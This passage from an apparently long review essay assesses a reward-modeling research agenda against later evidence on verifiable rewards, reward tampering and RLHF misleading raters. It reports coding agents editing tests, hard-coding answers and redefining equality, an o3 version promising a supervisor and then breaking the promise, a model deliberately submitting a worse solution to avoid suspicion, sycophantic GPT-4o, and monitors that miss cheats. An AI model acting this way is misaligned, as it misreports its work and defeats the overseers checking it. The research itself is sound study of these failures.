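Cautious training helped most where ordinary training had gone badly wrong, but it was not always the best method. On summaries with Qwen2.5 1.5B, a rival method did better, reaching 78.3%. In the Pythia 1B experiment, the final policy from cautious training had a higher gold reward than ordinary training had at its peak, so stopping ordinary training early would not have closed the gap. Cautious training still needed a KL penalty, though. With β = 0.001, the gold reward collapsed under both methods.

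The calculation measures how firmly the reward model ranks a response above or below average, not whether the ranking is right. If the reward model strongly favours lists, a response with an unnecessary list may keep most of its weight. Ensembles have the same weakness when all their members share an error.

### Rewards that a program can check

Developers can also avoid using a learned reward model on some tasks. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares the response with a known answer or runs unit tests to check that the model's code produces the correct output. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, recommended such checks wherever possible and called them "resistant to manipulation or exploitation".

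A month later, in January 2025, DeepSeek applied this on a large scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with rewards only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the required markers. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

DeepSeek said it did not use a learned reward model because it had found that policies could exploit one during large-scale training, and because keeping the model up to date would have taken extra computing power and complicated training. The first reason was the agenda's greatest concern. The second also applies to the agenda's main remedy, online feedback, which requires retraining the reward model repeatedly.

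Training ran at a far larger scale than in the academic experiments. According to the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*, it took 10,400 steps with 512 responses each, or about 5.3 million in total. The KL penalty was weak (β = 0.001), and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. The penalty therefore limited how quickly the policy could change, but not how far it could eventually drift from its starting point. Such drift is less risky with a checker than with a learned reward model, because a correct answer remains correct however unusual the text around it.

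DeepSeek still used learned reward models for the final DeepSeek-R1 model. It trained one on 66,000 comparisons to judge helpfulness and another on 106,000 labelled examples to judge safety. To discourage padding, it made the preferred and rejected responses in the helpfulness data similar in length. It also used a form of early stopping, applying these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning, because it had found that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking.

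### Confirmation, or a new target?

DeepSeek's decision can be read as confirming the risk described in the agenda. A leading developer tried learned rewards, found that policies exploited them under heavy optimisation, and avoided them where it could. This evidence comes from experience at a scale few researchers can match, but the January 2025 report included no experiment comparing the two kinds of reward.

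Another view is that checkable rewards only move the exploitation to the checker. Wang and colleagues argue that a checker is an imperfect substitute for what developers want, because it rewards the final answer regardless of how the model reached it. A model can guess the answer or make up its reasoning and still receive full reward.

*Kevin* (2025) trained language models to write fast code for graphics processors, starting from a slower reference version. A model with 7 billion parameters often copied the reference version or called it from within its own code, so the output was correct but the model had not done the task. The researchers switched to a more capable model with 32 billion parameters, which could solve more of the tasks legitimately. It still took shortcuts, such as rewriting only the simplest operations and leaving the important ones unchanged, so the researchers added a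 stricter check that gave no reward to any response using the reference library's functions. This is close to the agenda's idea of blocking an action, since nothing else in the response could make up for the lost reward. Agents that can edit files may go further and alter the tests, which is a form of tampering.

Better benchmark results do not prove that a checker is sound. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) cites work in which random and even incorrect rewards improved some models, such as Qwen2.5-Math, as correct rewards did. Part of the gain from this kind of training may therefore not depend on how accurate the reward is.

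Both readings are partly right, and how far each one holds depends on the task. In mathematics, the checker measures most of what developers want, so there is less to exploit. In programming, tests cover only part of the goal, but developers can read and correct a faulty test much more easily than an error inside a neural network. Checkable rewards do not help with the tasks the agenda was meant to reach, because no program can check them. In October 2026, Dandapanthula and colleagues wrote that developers still often train on learned reward models or language-model judges when the real standard is an expert's opinion, such as a doctor's review of a clinical note.

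## Did agents tamper with the reward process or mislead the people giving feedback?

An agent can get around even an accurate reward model by tampering with the process that computes the reward or by misleading the people whose judgements train the model. Leike and colleagues were unsure whether tampering would matter in practice, and said less about misled users. Since then, coding agents have altered the tests that check their work, and in one experiment, training a language model with RLHF made people worse at judging its answers.

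### The agenda's cure for tampering

The agenda's main remedy for tampering was model-based reinforcement learning, in which a planning agent scores predicted futures with its current reward model. Everitt and colleagues worked out when such an agent has no reason to tamper.

An ordinary agent tries to maximise the sum of its future rewards,

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

where Sₜ is the state of the world at step t and Θₜ stands for the reward function's settings at that step. The agent can raise this sum by doing its task, which improves Sₜ, or by tampering, which changes Θₜ. At step k, the planning agent instead maximises

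Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

It scores every future state with the settings in force now, so better-paying settings later on add nothing to the sum.

Everitt and colleagues illustrated this with a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks instead. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the reward function. The agent can also change it by stepping on certain tiles. The best plan for an ordinary agent is to set the reward to +1 for both rocks and diamonds, then collect both.

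A planning agent's actions depend on how it predicts its own later behaviour. One version predicts that after a correction it would gather diamonds, which its current reward function counts as a loss, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks. This agent does not seek a reward function that would give it more reward, but it protects a wrong one from correction, which Everitt and colleagues also count as tampering.

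Another version plans as if its current reward function would govern all its later choices. It has no reason to avoid the user or to step on the tiles, so it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds as intended. However, it can act inconsistently, for example by pushing rocks into the goal area and later removing them to make room for diamonds. It also does nothing to protect its reward function from accidental damage.

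The argument assumes that the reward settings affect the world only through the agent's own actions. If people or other agents can read the settings, the agent might change them to convince others that it will cooperate.

Planning with the current reward function also leaves the function's inputs open to tampering. Everitt and colleagues imagined a self-driving car that uses a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination, then stops driving. They proposed rewarding the car based on where it believes it is, because a car that knows it has faked its position does not believe it has arrived. But the reward function must then interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent can exploit it by entering belief states that the function interprets incorrectly.

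Developers do not usually train language models this way. In the method OpenAI described in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes the higher-rated responses more likely. This procedure does not have the model predict future outcomes and score them with its current reward function. If a coding agent changes a test and the altered test then passes, this kind of training reinforces the change. The evidence from language models therefore shows what happens without the agenda's proposed solution but does not test that solution.

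### Coding agents that altered tests

Programming tasks give agents easy opportunities for both kinds of reward hacking. An agent can tamper with the reward process by editing the tests, or game it by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often coding agents cheat to pass tests. They changed the tests in two existing benchmarks to contradict the written task. For example, a test might require the answer 3 where the instructions imply 2. They told the agents to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. No solution that followed these instructions could pass, so they counted every pass as cheating.

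On realistic tasks involving several files, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when the researchers changed a single expected value in the tests. When they added a test that contradicted an existing one, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and OpenAI's o3 49%. Cheating was less common on short, self-contained problems, where GPT-5 cheated 2.9% of the time when a single value was changed.

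The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model, cheated mainly by editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of tricks. Some of their programs counted how often a test had called a function and changed the answer based on the count. Others redefined equality so that every comparison came out true. That trick is hard to classify because the test file stays intact but its comparisons no longer check anything.

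The agenda suggested that careful software design might keep tampering from becoming a problem. Zhong and colleagues' results support this only in part. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them. This worked particularly well against Claude Opus 4.1, but agents could still write code that treated the tests as special cases. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero but also worsened performance on the original, solvable tasks.

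Instructions also greatly affected how often models cheated. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loosely worded prompt and 1% under the strictest one, which told it to stop if it found a flawed test. Under the same strict prompt, o3 still cheated 33% of the time. On the larger tasks, giving GPT-5 the option to flag the problem for a person and end the attempt reduced its cheating rate from 54% to 9%, but the same option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

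Agents behave differently when an honest solution can pass. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, gave three commercial coding agents 154 difficult programming problems and full access to the test files. Nine of the problems turned out to be ambiguous. In some of these, the tests accepted only one of several valid answers, and in others the tests broke the problem's own rules. The table shows how often each agent wrote answers to specific tests into its program or modified the test files:

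| Agent | Hard-coded answers, clear problems | Modified tests, clear problems | Hard-coded answers, ambiguous problems |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 0.7% | 0% | 44.4% |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 2.1% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0% | 0.7% | 22.2% |

The last column covers only nine problems, so 44.4% is four cases. None of the agents modified the tests on ambiguous problems. Gemini modified them once on a clear problem, even though its program was correct and would have passed anyway.

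The two benchmarks suggest that these agents cheat mostly when honest work cannot succeed. Similarly, in Lyu and colleagues' training experiments, planted exploits became dominant on hard problems but not on easy ones. Gabor and colleagues found that newer Claude models with reasoning cheated less on a fixed set of problems, but could not rule out that the cheating had only moved to harder tasks.

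Larger projects also give agents opportunities for gaming. *SpecBench* (2026) is a benchmark of 30 programming tasks, ranging from file parsers to operating system kernels. Some agents stored the answers to the visible tests in a lookup table instead of building the software. They did not alter the tests, so this was gaming rather than tampering.

All three benchmarks tested models after training, when passing earned them no reward. The results show that models can, and sometimes do, interfere with a checker, but not how training produced that tendency. The checkers were also ordinary test programs, not learned reward models.

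### What happens during training

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) reported that language models trained on easily exploited tasks sometimes went on to rewrite their own reward. This is tampering in the agenda's full sense, but *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that the experiment used brittle rewards that its designers meant the model to hack.

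In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in the production training it uses for its own models. Models that learned to exploit their tasks also misbehaved more widely. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as evidence that a model can come to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task. A grader is whatever scores the model's output, such as a reward model or a program that runs tests. Anthropic's researchers also tried telling the model during training that the exploit was allowed, which reduces the conflict between what the developers ask for and what they reward. According to Højmark and colleagues, this helps only partly.

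Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether a model's behaviour depends more on its beliefs about the grader as training continues. Ordinary tests cannot easily show this, because when the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims to satisfy the grader behaves just like one that aims to do what the developers want.

The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs so that the two aims conflicted. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented memos, articles and similar documents saying that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. They then gave both copies a programming task that could be finished only with a certain file-editing tool, which the copies had to promise a supervisor not to use.

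They did this with an early and a late version of o3, taken from a training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

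The late version was much more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. In one example, it wrote in its reasoning that leadership treats a broken promise as a serious failure, noted that the grader would run tests, and concluded that it should make the promise and then break it. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model could succeed only by falsifying a report.

Højmark and colleagues also used harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. They measured the difference between the two copies in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because percentage differences understate changes close to 0% or 100%. On this scale, the gap in the table grows from about 0.7 to 4.2. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence grew during training, although the increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. When the documents instead contrasted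 users with OpenAI's leadership, or either of them with an invented European law, the results changed comparatively little.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one the user and one OpenAI's leadership, and tested whether it could identify whom each model was trained to please. It worked in most cases. The exception was the model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of four evaluations. The researchers thought its training had been too weak to overcome the original model's leaning towards the grader. They also compared OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with a version that others had trained to exploit its tasks. On average, the original model shifted 33 percentage points in the grader's favour, and the exploiting version shifted 86.

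These figures come from versions of o3 that had no safety training and in which the researchers had implanted false beliefs, so they do not describe a released product. Breaking a promise to satisfy a grader is also not tampering. But the result complicates the agenda's claim that a better reward model can in principle solve gaming. If a policy correctly predicts what an accurate grader will reward and acts on that prediction, it earns full reward, and training has nothing to correct. Its behaviour may not differ from what the developers intended until later, when the grader is absent or mistaken.

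### Were the examples contrived?

Leike and colleagues called the existing examples of tampering "somewhat contrived", which was fair in 2018 because their main example was a video-game bug that no learning agent had used to raise its score. Some later evidence is also contrived. Denison and colleagues used deliberately flawed rewards, and Zhong and colleagues gave agents tasks that nobody could complete honestly.

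Other cases arose without such a design. Zhong and colleagues recount that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that o3 had replaced a timing function to trick the program that scored its work. Højmark and colleagues describe a later METR evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test set. They also report that Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

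The agenda's description is therefore out of date for agents that can edit files and run programs. It still fits more exotic possibilities, such as an agent overwriting the memory that holds its reward, which none of these cases involved. The coding agents that Gabor and colleagues tested rarely modified tests on ordinary problems, which suggests that tampering was not routine for those agents.

Wang and colleagues group test rewriting with tampering and camera-angle tricks because all corrupt what the evaluator observes. The 2017 robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object belongs in this group. It misled the people watching without altering the reward model's code or memory, so protecting the software would not have prevented this.

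### Users who are unreliable themselves

People can give bad feedback even when nobody deceives them. In the discussion under Vika's announcement of the agenda, Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, objected that we can't safely assume the user is a safe agent. Dai argued that people's judgement is known to work only in a narrow range of situations, and that a very intelligent AI might change the user's surroundings so much that their judgement no longer works. Dai thought this could count as a form of reward hacking, but noted that the agenda did not mention it.

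Leike agreed that the problem was important. He replied that anyone who relies on human feedback has to be confident that the person giving it has good aims, or at least notices when their own judgement is unreliable and asks for help. DeepMind was thinking about the problem, but it was outside the paper's scope. The agenda covered only aligning one agent with one user because he and his colleagues considered that the hardest technical part.

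Dai did not accept this division. He asked readers to imagine a user who is itself an AI, with sensible preferences in familiar situations and random ones elsewhere. If an assistant acts on those preferences in unfamiliar situations, it satisfies the user's preferences as they stand, but many people would not call it aligned. The difficulty arises even with a single user. Dai suggested a more modest position, in which researchers first learn to align an agent with a user they assume to be safe and state which problems would remain.

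Dai's objection resembles the problem of distributional shift in reward models, except that the person's judgement fails rather than the model's. It differs from deception, in which the rater has sound preferences but wrong information, so better information can correct the judgement. The user Dai describes may know all the facts and still judge badly, because the situation is too unlike any in which the user's values formed.

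### Raters who approved more wrong answers

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF teaches language models to mislead the people who rate them. They wanted to avoid the artificial conditions of earlier work, in which researchers had told or trained models to deceive. They took two models, each with about 7 billion parameters, and compared each one before and after RLHF.

One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained it against two reward models. One had learned from people judging similar arguments without a time limit. The other had learned from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare language models.

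The second model wrote programs. The researchers had too little human feedback to train a reward model for this task, so they imitated human judgement. In a pilot study, people had usually checked a program by running two or three simple tests. The researchers therefore rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests that came with each problem.

They then asked people to judge the models' work on 250 questions for each task. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program. The raters earned more for correct judgements and did not know which version of the model they were judging. The table shows the changes after RLHF:

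| Task and reward | Change in approval | All judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. After the models were trained with the task-specific reward model, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A developer who relied on the raters' approval would have concluded that the models had improved.

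The raters had not become careless. They used the full three minutes for answers from both versions, and spent slightly longer on programs after RLHF (558 seconds) than before (540 seconds). Between 71% and 90% of the raters made more errors, depending on the task and reward, so a few gullible people did not account for the result.

Reading the outputs showed some of the reasons. The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but afterward the evidence was more convincing and the arguments were more consistent. The programs became harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, and faulty programs often passed all of them. One faulty program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but every test its rater had written. The program from the model before RLHF passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the rater's first test.

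Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their outputs were correct. These models became more accurate and misled people far less often when their outputs were wrong. This supports the explanation that flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem. It does not show that the models trained for approval intended to deceive anyone, because training reinforced whatever earned approval, including some misleading outputs.

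The experiment was limited by its small models, the little time raters had, and the fact that each rater could only judge whether an output was right or wrong. Experts with several hours might have caught many more errors. The programming reward was crude, so it is unsurprising that the model learned to satisfy simple tests. The results with a reward model are harder to dismiss because it was trained on untimed judgements.

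The problem was also hard to detect from the model's internal activity. Wen and colleagues tried a method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the models from their own experiment.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the rollout on 25 April and began to withdraw the update three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

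In an early assessment, OpenAI said the update had combined several changes that each looked useful. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company reconstructed these causes itself, without a controlled experiment, so its assessment does not show how much the ratings contributed.

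The checks before release largely failed to reveal the problem. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for release measured flattery. OpenAI trusted the positive results over the testers' doubts and later called this the wrong decision.

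These users could recognize the flattery and still give it a thumbs-up, whereas the raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment mistook wrong answers for right ones. The users' immediate approval was a poor guide to what was good for them, so this case is closer to Dai's concern. OpenAI also noted that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. More ratings of the same kind would probably have strengthened the flattery. However, people noticed the flattery within days, and OpenAI could restore the earlier model.

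### Help for the evaluator

The agenda proposed recursive reward modeling, in which trained assistants help evaluators judge results they cannot judge alone. An assistant might have pointed out the gap between the robot's hand and the object, or written harder tests for the faulty programs. Leike and colleagues warned that this help must cover every aspect of the result, because the new agent might take any unchecked aspect in an undesirable direction.

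Wen and colleagues listed several methods that researchers had developed by 2024 to help human evaluators, including critiques by a language model, automatic test writing and debates between models. They noted that few researchers had tested these methods on subtle, misleading errors.

The two coding benchmarks provide a partial test. Gabor and colleagues asked language models to flag suspicious programs, and people then reviewed the flagged ones, much as the agenda envisaged. On clear problems, GPT-4.1 and an older Claude model made no mistakes. But the benchmark contained only 12 confirmed cases of cheating, and people checked only some of the unflagged programs, so they may have missed other cases.

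Zhong and colleagues had a more reliable standard, because every pass on their impossible tasks was a cheat. Their language-model monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% on the larger tasks. If an agent cheated in half of its attempts and a monitor caught 65% of the cheats, the agent would still be rewarded for cheating in about one attempt in six. The monitors worked alone, so the test does not show how well a person would do with their help, but it suggests that a language model's help becomes less reliable on complex work, where people need it most.
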